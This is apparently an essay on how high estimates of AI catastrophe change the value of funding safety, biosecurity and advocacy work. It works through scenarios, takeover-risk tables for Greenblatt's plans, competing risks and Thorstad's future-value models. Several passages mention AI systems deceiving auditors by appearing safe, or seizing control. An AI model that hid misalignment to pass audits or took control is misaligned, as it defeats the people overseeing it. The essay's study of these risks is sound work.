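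A funder with no idea how much spending the problem requires could treat the amount as equally likely to fall within any doubling across a wide range. Suppose the range covers 20 doublings, from $1 million to about $1 trillion, and humanity survives if the field spends enough in time. Each doubling of the field's spending then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of survival. The catastrophe estimate is therefore 90% for a field that will spend $4 million, which is two doublings above $1 million, and 50% for one that will spend about $1 billion, which is ten. The next doubling adds 5 points in either field, but it costs $4 million in the first and about $1 billion in the second. So the more pessimistic estimate goes with the better funding opportunity, as it did for the almost unfunded field in the earlier table.

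### Anthropic's three scenarios

The AI company Anthropic says it plans its safety research around uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques, such as training AI systems on human feedback, are largely sufficient, and the main risks come from misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

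Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios roughly correspond to safe, winnable and hopeless worlds for technical research. Anthropic expects such research to have the most impact in the intermediate scenario and to make little difference to the risk in the pessimistic one. In the pessimistic scenario, it would instead try to show that safety techniques fail, so that the world's institutions can stop the development of dangerous AI. A world that is hopeless for research may therefore be winnable for a campaign to halt AI development. A funder has to estimate separately, for each kind of work, how much extra funding would reduce the risk on average across these worlds.

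Anthropic calls this a portfolio approach, but it doesn't say how likely it considers each scenario, and the value of research depends heavily on those probabilities. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in the intermediate scenario is 50%. If that scenario is 60% likely and the other two are 20% likely each, the overall catastrophe estimate is 50% and the average slope for research is 0.15. If the intermediate scenario is 10% likely and the others are 45% likely each, the estimate is still 50%, but the slope is 0.025. The same research is therefore worth six times as much under the first set of probabilities.

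In July 2026 the page still showed its original date of March 2023 and no revision note. A 2025 note on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a procedure that could help identify a pessimistic world. Developers audit an AI system several times during training, go back a few stages if they find signs of misalignment, and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

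Finding out which scenario we are in can be very valuable when the most useful work differs between scenarios. Suppose the intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely. A $1 million research grant saves 5,000 lives in the intermediate scenario and none in the pessimistic one, while a grant for a campaign to halt development saves none in the intermediate scenario and 5,000 in the pessimistic one. Without further information, either grant saves 2,500 lives in expectation. A funder who knew which scenario was true could save 5,000 with every grant.

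Good audit results may reveal little, because a system that passes even very hard tests may be safe or may just be good at appearing safe. Anthropic points out that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Repeated failures would therefore be stronger evidence for a pessimistic world than repeated successes would be against one. The company hopes that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside an AI system, will eventually help people distinguish safe systems from those that only appear safe.

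A portfolio can also include work that helps in one world and does harm in another. Critics of Anthropic's approach have made this point about building ever more capable models to study them. Building them might lower the risk by two in a million in an intermediate world but raise it by three in a million in a pessimistic one, by speeding up a race that nobody should be running. If the intermediate world has a 50% chance and the pessimistic one 40%, the work raises the overall risk by 0.2 in a million. Anthropic acknowledges the trade-off and argues that some safety research is impossible without the most capable models. That argument omits the probability of each world, and whether it succeeds depends on those probabilities.

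### Greenblatt's plans

Worlds also differ in how much political will there is behind AI safety, and Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible futures this way in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of careful work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years over its rivals and uses it for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months for the same purpose. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. Under Plan E, there is almost no safety effort.

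Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concluded that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. He thought the priority under Plan E was to create more political will.

He and five co-authors have since made a fuller comparison in *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that the research nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends a version of Plan A in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify. The table gives risk estimates by co-author Eli Lifland, as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), and the range of odds that five of the six authors give for each plan happening.

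| Plan | What happens | Risk of AI takeover | Odds of it happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulation within the US buys time for safety, without sabotage | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
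| D | Companies race at almost full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact figures. Greenblatt is more optimistic, with a risk of about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. But he seems to have become less optimistic about Plan A. According to Hamamoto, the individual authors' estimates of the takeover risk under Plan A now run from 19% to 30%, all above the 7% Greenblatt gave in 2025.

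His newer figures support his earlier advice about where to focus effort. He gives Plan D a 28% chance of happening and a 45% risk if it does. The slope at that risk is about 0.25, so Plan D contributes about 0.07 to the average slope. Plan C contributes at most 0.03, even at the top of the authors' range of odds. Plan A contributes at most about 0.02, because it is unlikely to happen and leaves less risk to remove if it does. If a small technical grant adds the same amount to the log-odds under every plan, most of its value comes from unpleasant but likely worlds.

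Judging by the same table, the variance may be less of a problem than the extreme cases imply. If we take the midpoint of each range of odds and scale the midpoints to add up to 100%, the overall takeover risk is about 61%. The slope calculated from that figure is 0.238, and differences between the plans reduce it by only 0.021, to 0.217. A funder who ignored those differences would overvalue a grant by about a tenth.

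But this counts only differences in political will. Each plan's risk is also an average over how hard the technical problem might be. Lifland's 75% for Plan D could mean that three-quarters of Plan D worlds are hopeless and the rest are safe, in which case a small technical grant achieves nothing under that plan. The table doesn't show how much he thinks the technical difficulty varies, so a funder would have to ask him.

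The value of advocacy that makes a better plan more likely depends on how much the risk differs between plans. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, puts the risk at about 90% under Plan D and 70% under Plan C, so moving from D to C would reduce his estimate by 20 percentage points. The same move would reduce Greenblatt's by 25, though the comparison is rough because they used slightly different definitions of the plans. Even though Kokotajlo thinks Plan D is twice as dangerous as Greenblatt does, they should value a campaign for Plan C about equally.

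They should disagree much more about Plan A. Moving from Plan D to Plan A removes at least 60 percentage points of risk by Kokotajlo's estimates and at most 26 by Greenblatt's. Because Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about the default path, he should expect more than twice as much benefit from a campaign for an international slowdown, if both think the campaign is equally likely to succeed.

### Planning for the winnable worlds

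Someone who thinks most worlds are hopeless may ignore them and plan for the rest. This is valid up to a point, because a world in which neither of two projects would change anything adds zero to the expected value of each, and so doesn't affect the comparison between them. The hard part is deciding which worlds a planner may assume.

Yudkowsky warned about this in the April 2022 post where he proposed scoring safety work by log-odds. He called the goal "dying with dignity", by which he meant that people should keep fighting for survival without deceiving themselves about their chances. He was especially critical of people who adopt a clever scheme, reasoning that everyone is dead anyway if it fails. They assume away one unpleasant fact, then the next. After three independent assumptions with a 10% chance each, they are planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real.

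This is a good warning about how people reason, but it isn't an objection to expected value. The planner mistakenly multiplies the project's benefit by 10% when the correct figure is 0.1%. Yudkowsky thinks that people who reason this way usually don't count the assumptions they are making. A funder can ask applicants to list everything that has to be true for the project to help, with a probability for each.

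Maximizing average log-odds of survival causes a different problem. One reader of Yudkowsky's post compared a certain 0.5% chance of survival with a coin flip between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The coin flip gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should prefer it. But its average log-odds equal those of a 0.32% chance, so someone maximizing average log-odds would reject it. They would also avoid learning which of the two chances was real, because finding out lowers the log-odds on average.

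Another reader pointed out that expected value favours projects that succeed if the pessimistic model is wrong, while log-odds don't. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a pessimistic model that puts the chance of survival at 0.1%, and 10% confident that the chance is 50%. One project doubles the odds of survival only if the pessimistic model is right, and another multiplies the odds by 1.1 only if the chance is 50%.

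| Project | Added to the probability of survival | Added to the average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds in the pessimistic world | 0.09 percentage points | 0.62 |
| Multiplies the odds by 1.1 in the balanced world | 0.24 percentage points | 0.01 |

The modest project in the balanced world raises humanity's chance of survival more than twice as much, but it scores about 65 times worse on average log-odds. A funder should bet on the pessimistic model being wrong here, so this pessimist's best grant may be one that would be almost useless if their main model were correct.

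The conflict comes from averaging log-odds across worlds, which Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't require. If the funder instead calculates the overall probability of survival and then converts it to log-odds, both measures rank the two projects in the same order, because log-odds always rise when probability rises.

Yudkowsky's answer was that absolute probability is what matters in the long run. He recommended log-odds as a short-term guide while the chance of survival is very low, for people who expect more opportunities to multiply the odds later. He compared this to a gambler who stakes a fraction of their money on each bet and refuses a slightly favourable bet that could bankrupt them, because they expect to place more bets. As with Coral's nine fivefold improvements, a step that adds almost nothing to the chance of survival today can matter a great deal if enough others follow. If nobody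 will take the other steps, a funder should judge the work by how many percentage points it adds.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, accepted the strategy but disliked the slogan. The alternative he proposed in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, called outs, could still win the game, and plays as though one of them will come. Ladish found this more motivating than a slogan about dying. He reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing so often that every plan would fail.

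His most useful contribution is to distinguish convenient assumptions from things that have to work if humanity is to survive. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. Suppose, for example, that 2% of worlds are winnable. A piece of work that every successful plan needs is useful in all of them, so assuming that the other pieces succeed doesn't narrow that 2% any further. A scheme that depends on a particular stroke of luck may be useful in only a tenth of them, or 0.2% of all worlds.

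Several commenters replied that a card player knows which cards are left in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A plan that looks sensible if there is only one way to survive may block others that the planner hasn't noticed. Suppose a known way to survive exists in 1% of worlds, and unnoticed ones exist in another 3%. A drastic plan that raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points in the first group and lowers it by 20 points in the second reduces humanity's overall chance by 0.1 points. A planner who sees only the known way would count the plan as a gain of 0.5 points.

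Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern, but he thought a shortage of good plans was a bigger problem than an excess of dangerous ones. He also said he knew of no outs and was working on things an out might require. That is a sensible response to the commenters' objection, because such work doesn't depend on knowing which out is real. Better tests for deception in AI systems, for instance, would be useful whether humanity's best hope was a technical solution or an agreement to stop. A funder who believes most worlds are hopeless should look for projects like that, which help in as many of the winnable worlds as possible and do little damage in the others.

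## How other risks reduce the value of removing one

High risk from other sources lowers the value of a grant even if the grant works as planned, because a different catastrophe may kill the people it saved. This is true regardless of how tractable the problem is, because it follows from how probabilities combine.

### Two risks in the same period

Suppose that humanity faces an AI catastrophe with probability a and some other extinction-level catastrophe with probability b in the same period, and that the two are independent. Humanity survives only if it avoids both:

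s = (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a grant cuts the AI risk by δ, the gain in the probability of survival is

Δ = (1 − a + δ)(1 − b) − (1 − a)(1 − b) = δ(1 − b)

δ is the cut in one risk, and Δ is the resulting increase in the overall chance of survival. A funder can instead set Δ equal to δ and multiply V by (1 − b). The product ΔV is the same either way, as long as the funder applies the factor (1 − b) only once.

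The result depends only on the risk that the grant leaves in place, not on the AI risk, a. A 99% estimate of AI catastrophe therefore reduces the value of work on other risks.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. If the risks are independent, all the others together come to about 7.4% (since 0.9 × 0.926 is about five-sixths), so they reduce the value of AI work by only about 7%. In the running example, a grant that cuts the AI risk by one in a million would save about 7,400 lives instead of 8,000.

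Other risks reduce the value of biosecurity work much more. The table shows how many lives a grant would save by cutting the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by one in a million, if AI is the only other risk.

| AI risk | Lives saved by the biosecurity grant |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7,200 |
| 50% | 4,000 |
| 90% | 800 |
| 99% | 80 |

If the AI risk is above 97.5%, the biosecurity grant saves fewer lives than the health charity's 200. This comparison slightly undervalues biosecurity, because the people the charity saves also face the AI risk. A funder who is nearly certain of AI catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to prefer AI work to biosecurity work, if each would cut its risk by the same amount. But the funder has no reason, so far, to value AI work itself less.

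### Several ways for AI to go wrong

A very high estimate of AI catastrophe can lower the value of a grant if the estimate covers several kinds of catastrophe and the grant addresses only one. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as finding it most plausible that an AI system would seize control of the future. He also lists a slow slide, in which people hand over more and more power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful systems. A grant for detecting deception in AI systems may greatly reduce the risk of a seizure of control, but it does nothing to stop a dictator from misusing an obedient system. Most of the other AI risk is therefore part of the background risk that can lower the grant's value.

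Suppose three independent failure modes each have a 60% chance of causing catastrophe. The chance of survival is 0.4³ = 6.4%, so the overall AI risk is 93.6%.

| Failure modes removed | Chance of survival | Points gained by the latest removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | – |
| One | 16% | 9.6 |
| Two | 40% | 24 |
| Three | 100% | 60 |

Each removal multiplies the chance of survival by 2.5, so later removals add more percentage points than earlier ones, even though the three failure modes are equally bad and each removal is equally thorough.

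A funder who can cover only one failure mode, and expects nobody to cover the others, should credit the work with 9.6 points instead of 60. That is still about 770 million lives saved in expectation, so the argument justifies valuing the project 84% lower but not dropping it. The reduction shrinks quickly as help from others becomes more likely. A 20% chance that other funders will remove both of the remaining modes raises the expected gain to 19.7 points.

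Increasing returns can still stop a good programme from starting. Suppose the money needed to remove one failure mode could do as much good elsewhere as adding 30 points of survival. The first removal adds only 9.6 points and the second adds 24, so neither justifies its cost. But removing all three adds 93.6 points, slightly more than the 90 points' worth of good the money could do elsewhere. As with Coral's nine improvements, three funders acting separately might never begin. A pledge that takes effect only if others cover the remaining modes would solve this problem.

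However, each funder would be wrong simply to assume that the others will pay. If each removal cost 40 points, the whole programme would cost 120 and gain only 93.6. But if every funder assumed the other two would pay, each would expect a gain of 60 for a cost of 40, and all three would fund a programme that isn't worth its total cost.

Failure modes rarely carry equal risk, so a funder has to choose which one to reduce. A cut of a given size does the most good when applied to the largest risk. If S is the overall chance of survival and r is the risk from one mode, cutting r by δ raises S by δS/(1 − r). With risks of 80%, 50% and 20%, for example, the chance of survival is 8%. Cutting the 80% risk by 5 percentage points raises that chance by 2 points, compared with 0.8 points for the same cut to the 50% risk and 0.5 points for the 20% risk.

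But the same effort may not produce the same cut. If effort adds a fixed step k to the log-odds of avoiding any one failure mode, it lowers that mode's risk by about k × r(1 − r), and the gain in overall survival is

kSr

The 80% mode is still the best choice, now by a factor of four over the 20% mode. S is the same for all three, so pessimism about the overall outcome lowers the value of every option without changing their order. MIRI was choosing between technical research and a shutdown, either of which would have been enough, so the better bet was the one more likely to succeed. But when humanity has to avoid every failure mode, the money is usually best spent on reducing the most likely one.

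### Dividing a budget between risks

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. It assumes that each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount, called the risk's addressability. If the chance of surviving a risk is p and a dollar raises it by t, the dollar multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 + t/p. The first dollar should therefore go to the risk with the highest t/p. Spending on that risk raises p, which lowers t/p, and once t/p has fallen to the next-highest risk's level, the budget should cover both.

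In one example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, or 1.6% overall. Raising the 4% to 9% brings overall survival to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% brings it only to 3.2%. The 5-point increase helps more because it multiplies overall survival by 2.25, whereas the 40-point increase only doubles it.

Most people don't find this intuitive. Elga and his co-authors asked members of the public to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk and to split $100 million among three disasters, given the chance of each and the effect of spending on it. In the first experiment, the 783 people who passed the attention check spread the money too evenly. They favoured the more addressable risks but put too little into the ones humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model fitted to their answers, addressability had about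 80% of the weight needed to match the best allocations, while the chance of survival had only about a quarter.

A second experiment, with 1,289 people, described the same problems in terms of survival. Some participants also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of surviving each disaster, but the errors persisted. The participants were members of the public, not grantmakers, and Elga and colleagues concede that a constant return per dollar is unrealistic. Still, a foundation could adopt their remedy at almost no cost by comparing whole portfolios, each labelled with the overall risk that would remain, instead of comparing projects one at a time.

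Which risk is reduced matters much less when every risk is small. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, the same percentage-point cut is worth only 10% more against the larger risk. Ord acknowledges in Appendix D of *The Precipice* that the effect matters very little when all the risks are close to zero. For ordinary estimates, adding up the separate reductions is accurate enough.

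Comparing whole risks by their probabilities is a fair approximation when the AI risk is about one in six. *A critique of The Precipice* considers an extinction risk of one in six from AI and one in 100,000 from asteroids, and finds that eliminating the AI risk is worth at least 17,000 times as much as eliminating the asteroid risk. If the risks are independent, the exact ratio is 20,000, because the value of eliminating a risk is proportional to its odds (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). At an AI risk of 99%, the ratio of the probabilities is 99,000, but the ratio of the odds is 9.9 million.

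The same critique objects to Ord's rule that, when nobody knows which risks are more tractable, the world should allocate resources in proportion to each risk's share of the total risk. The reason is that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability, which he admits is a key parameter. The objection is fair, and the formula from Elga and his co-authors strengthens it. In that formula, addressability matters exactly as much as the chance of survival, so a risk that is ten times harder to reduce deserves the next dollar only if the chance of surviving it is ten times lower.

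### The cost of biosecurity

In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published a widely cited estimate of the cost of reducing the risk of extinction from biological causes. They imagined a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk by 1% of its current level. They took 10¹⁶ years of human life to be at stake, equivalent to a population of 10 billion lasting a million years. To get the cost per life-year, they divided the programme's cost by the product of the expected number of biological catastrophes per century, the life-years lost in each, and the 1% reduction. In their Model 3, the expected number is 0.00005 to 0.00014 catastrophes per century, which gives a cost of $18–50 per life-year.

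The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objected that this leaves out every other way humanity could die out. He let r be the total risk per century, made up of a biological risk b and a non-biological risk n, and kept r the same in every century. Ten billion people live 10¹² life-years in a century, so the expected number of future life-years is 10¹² times the sum of the chances of surviving one century, two centuries and so on. Over a long future that sum is very close to 1/r − 1. The programme lowers r by 0.01b, so it adds

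10¹² × (1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r) = 10¹² × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b))

At a total risk of 20% per century, Model 3's cost rises to $7,100–20,000 per life-year, which Thorstad compares with about $100 for the best global health charities. Model 1 assumes a far higher biological risk, and its cost is $50–200 per life-year, so under that model biosecurity could be more or less cost-effective than those charities.

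Very little of the 400-fold rise comes from risks in the same period, so it supports the argument about competing risks less than it appears to. Thorstad assumes for simplicity that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never occur in the same century, so his model contains no overlap. The table adds a row showing the effect of overlap alone, calculated with the product formula.

| Risk included | Model 3, cost per life-year |
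|---|---|
| Biological risk only (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | $18–50 |
| A further 20% risk in this century only (product formula) | $22–63 |
| 20% total risk in every century (Thorstad) | $7,100–20,000 |
| 20% total risk in every century, with the programme working only in this one (Thorstad) | $35,000–100,000 |

A 20% chance of dying from something else this century raises the cost by a quarter. Nearly all the rest of the increase comes from assuming that humanity will face the same 20% risk in every later century, which cuts its expected future from ten thousand centuries to four. If the total risk is 1% per century, Thorstad's formula gives the original figure of $18–50. His result therefore depends mainly on how dangerous later centuries will be, and it would not hold if the time of perils hypothesis is right.

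Thorstad points out that people who argue that existential risk is very high usually mean to strengthen the case for reducing it, but may weaken it instead. Within a single period, this happens only when they emphasize a risk other than the one they want to reduce. For example, a biosecurity advocate who insists that AI will almost certainly kill everyone weakens the case for biosecurity. The same claim doesn't weaken an AI safety advocate's case, provided the proposed work covers all the main ways AI could kill everyone.

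### Disasters that leave survivors

In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that other potential catastrophes raise the amount a society should be willing to pay to avert any one catastrophe. The catastrophes they consider destroy part of a society's consumption, and a loss hurts more when people are already poor.

In their simplest example, consumption is 1 today, and two catastrophes are each certain to halve later consumption unless averted. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so extra consumption adds most to welfare when consumption is lowest. If neither catastrophe is averted, later consumption is 0.25 and later welfare is −4. Averting one raises later welfare to −2, and averting the other raises it to −1, so the first success is worth twice as much as the second. In the earlier example with three failure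 modes, by contrast, the first success was worth less than a sixth as much as the last.

A society facing only one of these catastrophes would give up 33% of its consumption, now and in the future, to avert it. If it faced both, it would give up 40% to avert either one, but only 60% to avert both, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful. If averting each one costs 35% of consumption, the society does best to avert exactly one, although averting either would pass a cost-benefit test if the two were evaluated separately.

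The result holds only if people's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, is above 1. In the example it is 2. At exactly 1, each halving of consumption does the same damage whatever else happens, so the interaction between risks disappears.

Extinction is different because it leaves nobody for a second catastrophe to make poorer. Background risk can therefore raise or lower the value of a grant, depending on whether anyone survives the other disaster and how well off they are. Very high estimates of AI catastrophe often include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Suppose a 99% estimate consists of a 66% chance of extinction and a 33% chance that humanity lives on under AI control, with lives half as good. Preventing a pandemic would still help those survivors, so biosecurity work would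 keep 17.5% of its value, rather than the 1% it would keep if the whole 99% were extinction.

Martin and Pindyck also warn against choosing projects one after another. They give an example with three catastrophes where averting the first is by far the best single choice and averting all three is better still, but the best plan is to avert only the second and third. A foundation that starts with its strongest proposal and then looks for additions would miss this plan because it would already have funded work to avert the first.

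Martin and Pindyck's later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), counts deaths as well as lost consumption. An earlier version, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, treats a fall in consumption as a marginal loss for those who suffer it, and death as a total loss for a fraction of the population. In the 2019 paper, avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption, partly because economies may also collapse for other reasons. The risk of pandemics likewise makes it more valuable to prevent economic collapse. These disasters leave survivors, so the finding doesn't carry over to a pandemic that kills everyone.

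### When the risks are not independent

All the products above assume that the chance of avoiding one catastrophe is independent of the chance of avoiding another. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises researchers, including Ord, for dividing existential risk into nearly separate hazards in this way. War between great powers, for instance, could make both a reckless AI programme and a biological attack more likely.

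When AI risk shares a cause with another risk, removing the AI risk can add less to the chance of survival than it would if the two were independent. Suppose that relations between the great powers are equally likely to be good or bad. If they are good, the risks from AI and from pandemics are 10% each, and if they are bad, 50% each. Both risks average 30%, so under independence, removing the AI risk would add 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. The true gain is 17 points, because most of the worlds that AI would have destroyed have bad relations, and a pandemic is also likely in those worlds. Improving relations would help more than its effect on either risk alone indicates, since moving from bad to good lowers both risks and raises the chance of survival from 25% to 81%.

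The same could be true within AI. A company that rushes its testing may be careless about deception, misuse and everything else. In the extreme case where the three 60% failure modes always occur together, the chance of survival is 40%. Removing one or two of them adds nothing to that chance, while removing all three adds 60 percentage points. A funder who suspects that haste causes all three should look for work that slows development or makes testing compulsory, because fixing a single failure mode might achieve nothing.

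Advanced AI might also change the other risks, so the b in the product formula should be the risk that remains in the worlds the grant saves, which may differ from today's. Suppose the other risks total 50% today. If humanity survives by building safe AI that helps it detect new diseases and settle conflicts, those risks might fall to 10%, and cutting AI risk by δ would be worth 0.9δ. If safe but widely available AI makes biological weapons easier to build, they might rise to 70%, and the same cut would be worth 0.3δ. A grant that works by halting AI development would leave them at 50%.

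So two AI grants that avert the same amount of AI risk could differ threefold in value because of the kind of survival they lead to. Nobody has good estimates of these effects. On Ord's figures, even if safe AI removed every other risk, AI work would be worth only about 8% more than the product formula suggests. These effects matter a great deal to a funder who thinks the other risks are also high.

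## How risk in later centuries changes the value of reducing risk now

Most of the people an AI safety grant might help have not been born yet. If humanity survives this century, it could last for thousands or even millions more, and many funders of safety work care most about that future. The expected length of that future depends on the risk in every later century, so a funder who expects those centuries to be dangerous too should put a lower value on surviving this one.

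In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad uses this point, which also drove his recalculation of biosecurity costs, to argue that believing existential risk this century is very high, say 20%, makes it harder to defend the belief that reducing it has astronomical value. Many longtermists believe both, and think that reducing the risk is worth far more than work on problems such as poverty.

### The Simple Model

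Thorstad begins with a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that every century carries the same extinction risk r, and that nothing valuable happens after extinction. Humanity has a (1 − r)^i chance of surviving i centuries, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

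Now suppose that a grant lowers the risk in this century alone. Surviving the century preserves its own value, v, and a future that is again worth v(1 − r)/r. The V of the basic equation is therefore

V = v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

Cutting the risk r by a fraction f lowers the probability of catastrophe by fr, so the cut is worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is therefore worth as much as half a century of human existence, whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%.

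Reducing the risk by an absolute amount f, from r to r − f, is worth fv/r, where v is the value of one century. This worth falls as r rises. A reduction of one percentage point is worth half a century's value at 2% risk, a twentieth at 20%, and about a hundredth at 99%.

Even a grant that removed all of this century's risk would add no more than v, the value of one century. Thorstad points out that a cut of one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century's value, and that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good than that.

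This removes the astronomical value, but a safety grant can still be worth funding. The $1 million grant in the running example saved 8,000 lives counting only people now alive, so events in later centuries don't affect that figure. Thorstad accepts that some work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to the present generation.

The r in V = v/r is the risk in each later century, not in this one. If this century's risk is a and every later century's is r, cutting this century's risk by an absolute amount f is worth fv/r, whatever a is. A high estimate of AI risk this century therefore lowers the value of that cut only if it also leads us to expect higher risk in later centuries. The Simple Model assumes this link by using the same r for every century.

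In Thorstad's models, optimism about existential risk makes a given reduction in that risk more valuable but does nothing to cause it. The title of Vanderbilt University's 2023 announcement of the paper, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, could therefore mislead a funder.

### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives. Thorstad tries several rates of growth in the value of each century. Under linear growth, the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as the present one, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. Under quadratic growth, the Nth century is worth N² times as much, and the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut.

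| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

If later centuries are more valuable, reducing risk now is worth more to both optimists and pessimists, but the increase is far larger for optimists because only they expect humanity to reach those centuries. With linear growth in value, the same relative cut in risk is worth 100 times as much at 0.2% risk per century as at 20%. With quadratic growth, it is worth about 11,000 times as much. At 99% risk in every century, all four rows would show about 0.1v.

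Exponential growth can make the value of reducing risk now infinite if it outpaces the risk. Thorstad finds such growth implausible over long periods. If output per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

Longer-lasting reductions don't remove the problem either. If a project cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever, it is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r

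If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by 10%, to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century, while permanently cutting it by 90%, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries. Even the larger cut is still worth less when the starting risk is higher.

### The time of perils

Many people who think the present risk is high don't expect it to stay high. According to the time of perils hypothesis, usually traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, but the risk will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period.

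Let the danger last N centuries, with risk r in each, and let q be the risk per century afterwards. A future that begins in safety is worth V(SAFE) = v(1 − q)/q. Thorstad shows that a relative cut of f in this century is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V(SAFE)

The part before the plus sign is never more than fv, so any very large value must come from the part after it. In that part, fr is how much the grant reduces the probability of catastrophe, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the probability of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. The table gives some of Thorstad's results for a 10% relative reduction in risk when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

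| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

(The text of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger followed by 0.1% risk, but the formula and the draft's own table give 16.)

Reducing risk now has large value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will probably live a long and happy life if they survive the weekend, so they should spend heavily on surviving it. The other has to survive a whole year, and their chance of doing so is less than one in 10^35, so they would do better to make their remaining days pleasant.

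Thorstad holds the risk at 20% in this table. To see what happens as it changes, differentiate r(1 − r)^(N−1):

d/dr [r(1 − r)^(N−1)] = (1 − r)^(N−2) × (1 − Nr)

This is positive when r is below 1/N and negative when r is above 1/N, so the main term peaks at r = 1/N. A relative cut is worth most at 20% risk if the danger lasts five centuries, and at 50% if it lasts two. If it lasts one, the value keeps rising until the risk reaches 100%. The next table shows this for a 10% relative cut, with a risk of 0.1% per century afterwards.

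| Risk per century during the danger | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10v | 9v | 6.6v |
| 20% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v |
| 50% | 50v | 25v | 3.2v |
| 90% | 90v | 9.1v | 0.1v |
| 99% | 99v | 1.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts one century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 10v at any level of risk. If the danger lasts five centuries, the same cut is worth 4.1v when the risk is 20% per century and 0.01v when it is 99%, about 400 times less. If effort instead adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of surviving this century, as in the logistic model, the level of risk at which effort is worth most falls to 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts, or 50% for a single century.

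Thorstad's argument does not apply to an AI safety grant if AI is a single transition that humanity either survives or doesn't. But if the danger keeps coming back, very high risk removes almost all the value that the future adds to reducing risk now.

### One test or several

The N in these formulas counts separate tests, which need not be centuries. Each new generation of AI systems might be a test, since surviving the first dangerous system doesn't stop somebody from building a second.

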